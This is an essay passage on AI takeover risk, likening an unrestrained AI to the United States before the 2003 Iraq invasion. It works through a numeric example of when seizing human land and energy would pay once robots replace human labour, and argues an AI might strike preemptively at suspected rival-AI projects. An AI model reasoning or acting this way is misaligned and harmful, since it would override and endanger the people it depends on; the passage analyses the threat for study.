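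An AI would also lack most of the restraints that applied to Washington. It would have no voters and no soldiers to lose, and it might have no allies. At first it would probably still need people to run power stations and build chips, which would give them bargaining power. If robots began to take over that work, people would be like a state that knows its deterrent is becoming obsolete. For example, if human work is worth 50 units a year to the AI, and taking people's land and energy would gain it 30 units a year but lose it their work, the AI does better to cooperate. If robots later do most of the work and the human share is worth only 20, the AI does better to take the land and energy.

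This is not certain to end badly. An AI that valued human welfare would not want to break the arrangement, and some kinds of AI might make firmer promises than any government can. An AI might also want so little from people that it left them alone, but that would be reassuring only if it also avoided harming them by accident.

Even an AI that wanted nothing from people might see them as a threat because they could build another AI. Any laboratory with enough chips could be hiding a rival, much as any Iraqi factory could have been hiding a bomb. If the AI would lose little by attacking and could not rule out a secret project, it would have the same reason to strike on suspicion that the United States had in 2003. People would then have to prove that they were not building a rival AI, just as Saddam Hussein had to prove that he had no banned weapons, which he could not do.
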